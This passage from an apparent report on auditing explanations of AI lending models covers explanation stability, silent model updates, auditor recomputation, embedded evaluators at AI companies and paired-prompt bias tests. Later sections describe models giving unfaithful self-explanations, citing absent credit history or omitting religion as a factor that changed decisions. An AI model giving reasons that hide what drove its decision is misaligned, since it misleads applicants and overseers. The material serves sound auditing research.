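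The researchers altered every text in six ways, each at three levels of severity. They swapped neighbouring characters, deleted characters, replaced words with synonyms, deleted words, shuffled nearby words, and translated the text into German and back. For the character and word edits, the levels were 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the text. They tested six models on 200 texts from each of three datasets, so the 18 alterations produced 64,800 cases.

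For each version of a text, they deleted one word at a time and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. The word with the largest fall was the explanation. The flip rate is the share of texts for which this top word changes after the alteration:

flip rate = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[top(xᵢ) ≠ top(x̃ᵢ)]

Here x̃ᵢ is the altered version of text xᵢ, and the bracket counts 1 if the top words differ and 0 if they match.

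| Model | Parameters | Review snippets | News | Full reviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (encoder) | 110 million | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 |
| RoBERTa (encoder) | 125 million | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 |
| Qwen 2.5 (decoder) | 7 billion | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Llama 3.1 (decoder) | 8 billion | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 |
| Qwen 2.5 (decoder) | 14 billion | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 |
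| Llama 3.1 (decoder) | 70 billion | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 |

The encoders averaged 0.470 and the decoders 0.125, which is 73.4 per cent lower. Among the decoders, the rate was a further 44 per cent lower for the model with 70 billion parameters than for those with 7 to 8 billion. The gap between encoders and decoders remained when Zhang and colleagues counted only texts whose classification stayed the same. The encoders' classifications hardly ever changed, but the top word changed in nearly half the cases. In Workday's own use of such models for personnel and compliance screening, auditors objected because correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag.

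Most of the difference comes from alterations that are not harmless. Deleting words changed the top word in 83.4 per cent of cases for encoders and 19.8 per cent for decoders. Synonyms and back-translation, which are meant to preserve the meaning, changed it in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases for either. Deleting words can remove a "not", and then the explanation ought to change. It can also remove the top word itself. If the deletions were random, that would happen in about 12 per cent of cases, averaged over the three severities, which would account for more than half of the decoders' 19.8 per cent.

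As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison also doesn't show that the decoder design is responsible, because the smallest decoder has more than 50 times as many parameters as either encoder.

These are local explanations, each covering the words of a single text, so the rates don't transfer to a ranking or curve for 10,000 letters. Random flips in single letters largely average out in a global summary, but a consistent shift would remain, for example if every typing error made the model rely less on income. The provider can still apply the same procedure by rewording all the letters, recomputing the ranking, the curve and the tree, and reporting how much each has changed.

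Zhang and colleagues also state that the AI Act requires high-risk systems to provide explanations that are "consistent and auditable", and they advise organisations subject to audits to prefer decoder models. They cite the Act as a whole rather than a specific article, and its provisions on explanation don't support such a strong claim. Neither Article 13 nor Article 86, which requires meaningful explanations of individual decisions, limits how much an explanation may change when the input is reworded. Unstable explanations could still cause legal trouble. If two applicants send a bank almost identical letters and receive different main reasons, the bank will struggle to call both explanations meaningful. But the remedy might be a better explanation method, and nothing in the Act favours one kind of model over another.

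### Stable and wrong

A provider could make an explanation perfectly stable by returning the same list, "income, debts, time in job", for every model and every sample of letters, even though the list might be wrong in every case. Fixing the seed has a similar but milder effect. The auditor will get exactly the provider's number, including its sampling error. A match therefore shows that the provider reported its calculation honestly, but not whether another seed would have given a different ranking.

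Some of the apparent stability of large decoder models in the flip-rate study could come from ties. When several words tie for first place, Zhang and colleagues choose the leftmost. If a model is so confident that deleting any single word leaves its reported probability unchanged, all the words tie and the "explanation" is the first word of the text, before and after most alterations. Large decoder models can be very confident, but the study doesn't report how often this happened. Zhang and colleagues do warn that a model's explanations can be stable and consistently misleading.

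An explanation can also be faithful to a model without being stable. Zhou and colleagues' trees agreed with the random forest in about 95 per cent of cases on average, and generating more cases made the trees' structure far more consistent without improving that agreement much. A provider who reported only the share of matching outputs would have missed the difference in stability. The two properties need separate tests, and a provider that optimises for stability alone will tend towards explanations that are less informative about the model.

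### Is instability unavoidable?

Instability caused by sampling error can be reduced by using more data. The bicycle-hire rankings became much more certain when Neuhof and Benjamini used 1,000 observations instead of 50, and the trees converged on one structure once there were enough cases. This contradicts Leonelli's (2026) claim in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that the instability of post-hoc explanations is "not a correctable limitation of specific methods" but follows from approximating a complex function with a simpler one. That reason also doesn't apply to partial dependence and permutation importance, which don't use a simpler function.

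Leonelli's argument is stronger for similar inputs with different explanations. A complex model may really treat two similar letters differently, and more data won't change that. But a global summary averages over these differences, and the average over a fixed population of letters has a definite value that larger samples approach. If two features are exactly tied, no sample will settle their order, but the provider can report the tie.

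In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Their example is a credit model whose inputs include income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining the model with a new seed can change which of the two it relies on without changing how well it predicts, and a faithful ranking then has to change too.

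"Stable" here means stable under retraining. The theorem doesn't imply that the ranking for one finished model must change when it is recomputed, which is the case that matters for a filed explanation of a particular version. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models, but the result would describe a family of models instead of the one the bank uses, and retraining a large language model 25 times to produce a chart is impractical. The theorem does give a reason to expect the ranking to change between versions, because a new model can be just as accurate as the old one and still depend on correlated features in different proportions.

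### After a silent update

Annex IV requires the provider to identify the system's version, but a version name may not be enough. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a "silent update" if it affects users and no disclosure ties it to a named version and date. The change may be to the model itself or to something around it, such as a safety filter or the standing instructions. They examined nine companies that offer models over the internet and found none that lets an outsider verify that the model answering requests is the one described in its safety evaluation. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months.

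*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 hosted models and services every hour for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose parameters are public. Public parameters therefore help in reproducing an explanation only if the provider stores a copy and runs it on machines it controls.

A change of this kind can alter the behaviour that a global explanation describes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in a start-up while varying only the founder's name and university, which is close to computing partial dependence on those facts. Facchini sent identical prompts to one OpenAI model, available under the same dated name, in September 2025 and September 2026. Between the two runs, the advantage of an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested,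 and an advantage for founders with French names disappeared. Five weeks later, the university effect was 0.38.

A joint test of nine effects found a change (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test. Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI replaced the model or changed how it runs. Some of the change in such figures can also be ordinary variation, since the university effect for a newer OpenAI model rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run.

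Openly replacing a model can also make an explanation misleading. DeepSeek's older model gave funded founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other funded founders. With its successor, that gap shrank to about €9,000, but the gap in the share of founders who received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Somebody who still relied on the old chart of what drives the amount would have missed the growing gap in who received money.

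When a model is updated without announcement, the filed explanation stays unchanged, and nothing in the document indicates that the model it describes has been replaced. Notice periods offer limited help. Facchini found that the companies' stated periods ranged from nothing to six months and that no contract guaranteed them. Practice could be compared with policy for only two companies, and both had given less notice than they promised.

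*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies using hosted models manage updates like any other change to software they depend on. For the loan-letter model, the provider could keep 500 fixed letters and run them every week. If one recommendation in a hundred normally changes between runs, about five should differ from the previous week. Fifteen differences would occur by chance less than once in a thousand checks, so they would be a good reason to recompute the ranking, the curve and the tree. The 500 letters should include plenty from small groups, such as applicants who mention a pregnancy or a disability benefit, because a random selection would include very few of them.

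## When an auditor can rely on a provider's explanation

The provider of the loan-letter model wants the bank to buy the system and the regulator to accept it. The provider also picks the letters, lists the features, chooses the explanation method and sets the depth of the tree. An official who reads the result needs to know how much of it depends on those choices.

### Two defensible files for one model

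The two files below describe the same version of the model, and every number in them is correct.

| | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
| Letters used for the tree | 10,000 drawn at random from the bank's mail | 10,000, of which 1,000 mention a disability benefit |
| Reason for that choice | The sample resembles what the model will read | A random sample contains too few letters from small groups |
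| Tree with three questions | No question about disability benefits | The question about disability benefits comes first |
| Definition of importance | Rise in the error rate after shuffling | Share of recommendations that change after shuffling |
| Score for postcode | About zero | 3 per cent |

The model refers everyone who mentions a disability benefit. Only one letter in a hundred in the bank's ordinary mail mentions one, so the three questions in file A's tree are about other things. In file B, one letter in ten mentions one. A question about the benefit then halves the average impurity, from about 0.30 to 0.15, so the algorithm puts that question first. The postcode scores differ because the model uses postcode in a way unrelated to repayment.

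A provider that submits file A has not lied, since random sampling is standard practice and the definition of importance is Breiman's. But an official who reads it has no reason to ask about disability or postcode, as they would after reading file B. The provider may not have meant to hide anything if it stopped work when the results looked reasonable. Deliberate deception is also possible. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers have repeatedly shown explanations can look acceptable when the model is not.

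### The argument from opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative contexts, in which everyone wants the best possible system, and adversarial ones, in which the explainer and the reader want different things. A company that develops skin cancer software together with doctors is in a cooperative context. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial one. The paper deals with explanations of single decisions, such as those from LIME and SHAP, for models that read tables. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

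1. When the law calls for an explanation, the explainer and the reader usually have opposed interests.
2. An explainer with opposed interests has no incentive to reveal how the model works, and some incentive to make its decisions hard to contest.
3. Many different explanations fit the same decision, so the explainer can choose the one that suits it.
4. The reader cannot detect this choice by testing the explanation.
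5. Post-hoc explanations therefore cannot provide the transparency that the law is after.

Interests are rarely opposed completely, but they tend to be most opposed on the claims a regulator cares about most. Bordt and colleagues treat the company that builds a system and the company that uses it as a single party, because their interests typically align. The loan-letter provider and the bank are separate, and the bank loses business if the model refers good borrowers, so it has its own reasons to want the truth. That helps with claims about accuracy, but much less with the rule about disability benefits, because the bank loses only one applicant in a hundred to that rule and neither company would gain by publicizing it.

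A provider also has a good reason to be truthful if it risks a fine or a lawsuit for a false statement. However, a penalty for false statements doesn't deter a provider with two true accounts from filing the more flattering one.

The premise that many explanations fit the same decision is the one that changes most when the explanation is global. Bordt and colleagues base it on the geometry of a model's behaviour near a single person's data, which different methods can describe differently. A partial dependence curve has one correct value at each point once somebody has fixed the letters, feature labels, model version and editing method. The provider's freedom then lies in making those choices. A regulator could remove much of this freedom by prescribing the choices, or by requiring the provider to register them before seeing any results. This would be easier for tabular data, whose columns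 already exist, than for letters, whose features somebody has to define.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a reader can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decisions. They say a reader with enough access to do more would usually do better to test the decisions directly, which makes the explanation redundant. This seems right for the claim about pregnancy, which an auditor can refute with pairs of letters and no chart. But an explanation can still help an auditor test a claim about the model's general behaviour. A filed tree gives the auditor a statement from the provider to refute, which thousands of recommendations alone would not. It predicts the recommendation for every letter the bank will receive, so the auditor can count and read the cases where it fails.

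The argument therefore succeeds against an explanation that the reader has to take on trust, but is much weaker against one that the reader can recompute. Bordt and colleagues allow for this distinction when they write that anyone unwilling to grant the deployer any discretion has to forbid opaque models altogether, and that otherwise a model's acceptability depends on how well outsiders can examine and audit it. They leave that question to future research.

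### Whether the medical defence carries over

The philosophers Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations in medicine, which Bordt and colleagues consider a partly cooperative setting. Their opponents say such explanations are mere rationalisations. Rudin, for instance, argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, making the model unnecessary. Another critic's study found that explanation methods produced reassuring pictures even for untrained networks.

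Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts often can't describe how they reached a judgement either, and that people rely on those experts' explanations anyway. They claim three main benefits for clinicians: a better understanding of how a system responds to its inputs, more accurate decisions, and help with justifying those decisions to others.

A regulator gets part of the first benefit. An official who can use a tree to predict which letters the model will refer has learned something about the model. But a doctor finds out over months of use whether such predictions are right, while an official may read the file only once. In practice, the official has to run the model to check the predictions.

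Explanations can help people who decide individual cases make more accurate decisions. In the study of radiologists that Hatherley and colleagues cite, experts who saw explanations were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. But an official who reviews the loan-letter system approves a product and may never see an individual application.

Justification is the part of the defence that applies least well to auditing, and a footnote in the defence shows why. A manager rejects a proposal and cites the budget, but really fears losing their own position. Hatherley and colleagues say that a lack of money may still be a good justification, but they concede that an insincere one can't reliably guide action, because finding the money would not change the decision. Similarly, if a bank cites an applicant's income when its model rejected her for being pregnant,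 earning more would not get her the loan. A good reason may be enough for a doctor deciding on a treatment, whoever supplied it, but a regulator investigating discrimination needs to know which reason produced the decision.

The comparison with human experts is also less helpful here. People accept explanations that experts can't fully back up, but they are more careful when the expert has a stake in the outcome, which is why courts allow cross-examination.

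One part of the defence does suit a regulator. Hatherley and colleagues recommend combining post-hoc explanations with "institutional explanations", a term from Theunissen and Browning. These cover the design decisions behind a system, the efforts to avoid bias and how its engineers worked with users. The provider of the loan-letter model should have dated records of these, and an auditor can ask to see them.

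### What an auditor can recompute

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The file alone | Check the arithmetic and follow a letter through the tree | Whether any of the figures is right |
| The file, the provider's letters and the recorded recommendations | Refit the tree, add features and recount the disagreements | Whether the model really gave those recommendations, and whether the letters are typical |
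| Queries to the model | Recompute the fidelity, curve and ranking on letters of the auditor's choice | Whether the bank uses the same version |
| The model's weights and training data | Run a fixed copy and look for causes in the training data | Which other explanations the provider computed and discarded |

Auditors gain the most when they can query the system as well as read its recorded recommendations, because they can then choose the letters. They also need the instructions that accompany each letter and the code that converts the model's reply into a recommendation. Without these, they would be querying a different system. To check that they are querying the same version, they can rerun letters from the bank's records and see whether more recommendations change than normally would between identical runs.

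The loan-letter provider rents the model from a developer, so it probably doesn't have the model's weights (its parameters). It may be able to offer no more access to the model than queries, but it can still hand over any examples it used to adapt the model to lending. If loan officers referred applicants on disability benefits in the past, the model may have learned the rule from their decisions.

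Auditors with access don't always recompute a provider's results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company estimated what a malicious person could achieve by training its open-weight gpt-oss models further. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the experiments, so OpenAI asked them to review the methods and results instead, and recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others. Reviewers can find a bad inference from the data this way, but they largely take the data on trust. A tree for loan letters takes few enough resources to recompute that an auditor can check it properly.

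### A procedure for checking a tree

Suppose the provider has filed the tree from file A with a fidelity of 95 per cent on 10,000 letters, and the auditor can query the model. The check has four steps:

1. Draw fresh letters that the provider has never used, and write down beforehand what shortfall in fidelity would count as a failure.
2. Run the model on them and recompute the fidelity.
3. Study the letters on which the tree and the model disagree, and search for more like them.
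4. Repeat the analysis with features that the auditor has chosen without reference to the provider's list.

The auditor takes 2,000 letters from the bank's recent mail and runs each ten times to find the model's usual recommendation. This needs 20,000 calls. The tree matches the model on 1,840 letters, or 92 per cent. The standard error of the difference between the two fidelity figures is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0064

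The shortfall of 0.03 is more than four times as large, so chance is a poor explanation. If the model still approves 90 per cent of letters, the tree now closes only a fifth of the gap between a constant prediction's fidelity and perfect fidelity, not the half implied in the file.

There are several possible reasons. The mail may have changed, the model may have changed, the auditor may label letters differently, or the provider may have tried many trees and kept the one that did best on its own test letters. Rerunning the test on the provider's letters helps to tell these apart. If the tree still matches the model on 95 per cent of them with the auditor's labels, the reason is probably not a change in the model or a difference in labelling.

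The auditor then reads the 160 letters on which the tree and the model disagree. Twenty of them mention a disability benefit, and no other letters in the sample do, so the tree fails to match the model on every letter that mentions one. That is enough to justify asking the bank for more such letters, or adding the benefit to letters that the model approves and running them again. The auditor must leave these extra letters out of the fidelity figure, because they were picked from a group where the tree was known to fail.

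In the last step, a colleague who hasn't seen the provider's feature list reads the other 140 disagreements, along with 140 letters on which the tree and the model agree. Suppose the colleague notices grammatical mistakes typical of second-language writers. Of the 1,980 letters that don't mention the benefit, 200 contain such mistakes, and the tree is wrong about 56 of them, or 28 per cent. It is wrong about fewer than 5 per cent of the rest. The auditor refits the tree with the new feature and tests it on another batch of letters. The second batch matters because auditors also choose which features to try, and one who tries 50 irrelevant features at the usual 5 per cent significance level can expect two or three false alarms.

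If the tree's fidelity had held up and its disagreements with the model had shown no pattern, the auditor could have relied on it as a description of how this version usually treats this bank's mail. The assurance would still be weak for small groups. Even if the tree matched the model on all 20 letters that mention a disability benefit, the true disagreement rate for such letters could still be about 14 per cent.

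The procedure can't show how many trees the provider fitted before filing this one. That information is in the provider's records, and an outsider can see them only by invitation or legal order.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two developers of the most advanced models have begun letting outside evaluators see internal records. The evaluators examine claims about dangerous behaviour and the pace of research. The published plans do not cover credit decisions, but the terms of access are still useful because they show how much of what an evaluator sees can be made public.

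In 2025, OpenAI gave some assessors models with fewer safeguards, early versions of models, and the reasoning that models write before they answer. Excerpts from its contracts show that assessors had to submit publications to the company for written approval and that the outputs of unreleased models were confidential.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) went further, announcing on 15 October 2026 that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, now had "employee-like access". The stated aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require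 them to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

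A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, saying the material could help other AI developers, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that objections to publishing the report did not justify refusing to show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. The Court of Justice took a similar view of trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

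Access to internal information can still affect the verdict that the public reads. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't fully check that judgement, but it at least comes from outside the company.

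OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce set out its terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

- Its staff have six weeks to review selected internal evaluations, many transcripts and some safety case documents, and to test a handful of models.
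- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access.
- Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings.

Transluce states that the pilot's access is not comparable to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

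Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The terms also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

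Apollo Research's assessment starts from specific claims, for example that training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' controls. An evaluator who starts from a claim can ask for the records most likely to refute it, while one who starts from the company's explanation first sees what the company chose to show. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends starting from claims and says many of its principles come from auditing in other high-stakes industries.

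Transluce has committed to publishing what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. An auditor of the bank's loan-letter model could do the same. If the auditor asked for every tree the provider had fitted and received only the one in the file, disclosing this would help the regulator judge how far to trust that tree.

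## What direct tests, self-explanations and model internals can show

An auditor can often test a claim without any explanation of the model. Suppose the provider of the loan-letter model makes the three claims below.

| Claim | Direct test | What the provider's tree, curve and ranking offer |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats men and women alike | Change the applicant's sex in each letter and compare the recommendations | An average effect, if sex is on the feature list |
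| The model never refers an applicant because of a pregnancy | Add a pregnancy to letters and compare the recommendations | An average in which the few relevant letters hardly count |
| The model's error rate on unusual letters is acceptable | Compare its recommendations on such letters with the right answers | Almost nothing, because none of them reports how often the model is wrong |

### Two versions of each letter

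To test the first claim, the auditor prepares two versions of each of 2,000 letters, one from a man and one from a woman. Only the name and words such as "husband" and "wife" differ. The average result of this paired-prompt test equals what partial dependence on sex would give, but the auditor also keeps the result for each pair.

| | Woman's version approved | Woman's version referred |
|---|---|---|
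| **Man's version approved** | 1,700 | 60 |
| **Man's version referred** | 20 | 220 |

The model approves 88 per cent of the men's versions and 86 per cent of the women's. Only the 80 pairs with different recommendations contribute to this gap. If sex made no difference, about 40 of them should go each way. McNemar's test measures how far the two counts, b = 60 and c = 20, are from an even split:

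χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 39² / 80 ≈ 19.0

A value this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests, and the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. The claim is therefore false for this version of the model, with these instructions and letters like these.

The claim still fails after accounting for random variation in the model's answers. If one recommendation in a hundred changes between identical runs, about 20 of the 80 differences are noise, but noise should split evenly between the two directions. Because of this noise, the auditor can't cite a particular pair as proof of discrimination without running it again.

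If the counts had been 40 and 40, the average gap would have been zero and McNemar's test would have shown no difference. The model might still have treated dozens of applicants differently because of their sex, favouring some women and disadvantaging others. The provider therefore has to say whether "alike" refers to the average or to each applicant.

To test the pregnancy claim, the auditor can add "we are expecting a baby in June" to 2,000 letters that the model approves. A second set with "we are moving house in June" shows whether any extra sentence has the same effect. A third set, with a sentence about unpaid leave for a course, helps to separate the effect of the pregnancy from the effect of the loss of income it may suggest.

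If the auditor runs every version ten times and the usual recommendation never changes, the true rate of change for such letters is probably below 3 in 2,000, or 0.15 per cent. If 400 of the bank's 100,000 letters a year mention a pregnancy, that is less than one affected applicant a year. This is far stronger evidence than a short bar on an importance chart, though it doesn't prove that the recommendation never changes. The estimate also holds only if applicants mention pregnancies much as the auditor did.

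### Audits of hiring and lending

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran paired tests of this kind on 14 language models, using fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real American job adverts. The two candidates in each pair had the same education and work history but different names. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for 24,024 pairs with names typical of Black and White Americans, and 13 of the models did the same for 48,048 pairs of men and women.

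GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92 points. The later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and women, by up to 5.80 points.

GPT-5.4 mini's average gap between men and women was only 0.11 percentage points. Yet it chose only the man in 1,738 pairs and only the woman in 1,684, so its answer differed in 7 per cent of pairs. Some of these differences may come from the particular names rather than the candidate's sex. Testing pairs with two women's names would show how many.

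*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest audit to the loan-letter example. It used 8,373 real mortgage applications from mostly Black, mostly Hispanic or substantially Asian neighbourhoods in five American states. It paired each application with a second version that kept the applicant's own finances but substituted the minority share and relative income of a mostly White neighbourhood with closely matched income in the same metropolitan area. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters approved or denied both versions and chose reasons from a standard list of nine.

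Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood versions more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7 per cent of the original applications and 34.0 per cent of the altered ones. Telling this model to ignore neighbourhood demographics reduced its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

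The fourth model, Mistral 7B, had almost no gap in its decisions, but the reasons it gave differed between the original and altered applications. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it cited the uninformative reason "Other" for 51.3 per cent of the originals and 7.7 per cent of the altered versions. A surrogate tree, importance ranking or paired test would miss this difference if it covered only approval decisions.

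These gaps may not be the same size at a real lender. The applications lacked credit scores and savings, which could have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues also didn't use the prompt format the models were trained on.

Both audits tested Llama 3.1 8B. It favoured Black names in hiring and disadvantaged minority neighbourhoods in lending, so a provider can't cite a hiring audit as evidence about loans. Even within hiring, the result depends on the prompt. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports little bias in simple tests of several models, but gaps of up to 12 percentage points when the prompts included details such as a company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The loan auditor should therefore test the model with the bank's actual instructions.

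### Error rates by group

To test the claim about unusual letters, the provider has to define "unusual", set a limit for "acceptable" and have a right answer for each letter. Suppose the provider defines unusual letters as those from applicants with income from more than one country, and sets the limit at an 8 per cent error rate. Experienced loan officers agree on the right recommendation for 400 such letters, and the model gets 24 wrong, an error rate of 6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 3.7 to 8.3 per cent, which includes the limit, so the test doesn't settle the claim. With 1,600 letters and the same error rate, the interval would run from 4.8 to 7.2 per cent, and the claim would hold.

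The provider should report wrong approvals and wrong referrals separately, because they harm different people. It should also break both down by sex, since a model can pass the paired test for sex and still make more mistakes about women.

For example, suppose the provider repairs the model so that changing an applicant's sex never changes the recommendation. The repaired model wrongly refers 40 per cent of creditworthy applicants who mention a career break and 10 per cent of those who don't. If 30 per cent of creditworthy women and 10 per cent of creditworthy men mention one, the rates of wrong referral are

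women: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%

men: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%

The paired test and the error rates are both correct. The paired test measures only the effect of changing the applicant's sex, while the error rates also reflect other differences between men's and women's letters.

### How well a model's own explanation predicts its behaviour

A language model can also explain its own decisions. If the bank asks why the model referred a letter, the model will produce a clear paragraph in a few seconds, at almost no cost. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next.

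They turned records from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, into short descriptions. One of 18 models answered a question about a description and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess the first model's answer to a real case that differed in at most two features. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

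gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. The formula makes the same correction as comparing a surrogate tree with a constant prediction.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, depending on the model that gave the explanations. This is evidence that self-explanations contain information about behaviour. But the explanations left most of the predictors' errors uncorrected, and 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

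In one of these failures, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. Someone who read only the first explanation would have concluded that the victims' sex played no part.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain was only about 2 to 4 percentage points higher with the models' own explanations. For the GPT-5 family, it was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a sensible account of the case that another capable model could also write.

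The tests used tabular data and gave the models no obvious incentive to mislead. Mayne and colleagues caution that an average score like this may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

### A true reason can still be bad advice

Applicants who are denied usually want to know what to change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) examined 141,750 explanations that 20 language models wrote for denied requests. The decisions came from seven sets of exact rules, including those for American food assistance, public housing and student aid, so a program could compute which changes would reverse each decision.

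In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and already had a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a denial, but the model's explanation mentioned only the assets. The explanation was true, but a family that spent down its assets and applied again would be denied again because of the home.

Arunkumar counted an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the decision without altering the request itself. When several reasons applied, explanations from the most advanced models met this standard in 92 to 99 per cent of cases, and those from open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so in 23 to 70 per cent. With four or more independent reasons, the average for the most advanced models fell to 84 per cent.

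The standard is lenient, because an explanation can meet it by naming the right facts without saying how to change them. When Arunkumar asked three of the smaller models exactly what the person should change and then applied their answers, the advice worked in only 17 to 21 per cent of cases.

Checking whether the stated reasons were true didn't reveal the problem. Three language model judges gave 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations one of the top two marks on a five-point scale for correctness, and useful explanations outscored useless ones barely more often than chance. When Arunkumar instead asked the strongest judge whether acting on the explanation would work, it ranked the useful explanation higher about 97 per cent of the time.

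The same gap could hide discrimination in the loan example. Suppose an applicant has a low income and is pregnant, and either fact is enough for the model to refer her. An explanation that cites her income is true, yet she would still be referred if she earned more. The bank can check this by raising the income in her letter and running the model again. If the model still refers her, the bank can also remove the mention of her pregnancy.

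A model that explains loan decisions also can't read the lending rules, because nobody has written them down, whereas most of Arunkumar's models could read the rules. Gemma 4 31B, one of the strongest open models in the study, gave useful explanations in 97 per cent of cases when it could read the rules and in 58 per cent when it couldn't.

### Why a fluent account is not yet evidence

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. Lending studies contain examples of both.

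Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 on pairs of loan applications that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, it called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. It gave religion as a reason in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

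In the mortgage audit, a Llama model adapted for finance gave unsound explanations for some of its denials. It cited credit history in 52.6 per cent of denials for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9 per cent for the matched White neighbourhoods, but the applications contained no credit history.

A reader can't tell from a model's self-explanation whether it omits a factor that affected the output. The explanation becomes useful as evidence once someone derives a prediction from it and tests that prediction. If the explanation gives a missed payment as the reason for a referral, the auditor can delete the missed payment from the letter and run it again. The bank could also ask the model to state its general lending rules, have a person or program apply them to new letters, and measure their fidelity to the model's decisions, as it would for a surrogate tree.

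### A replacement inside the network

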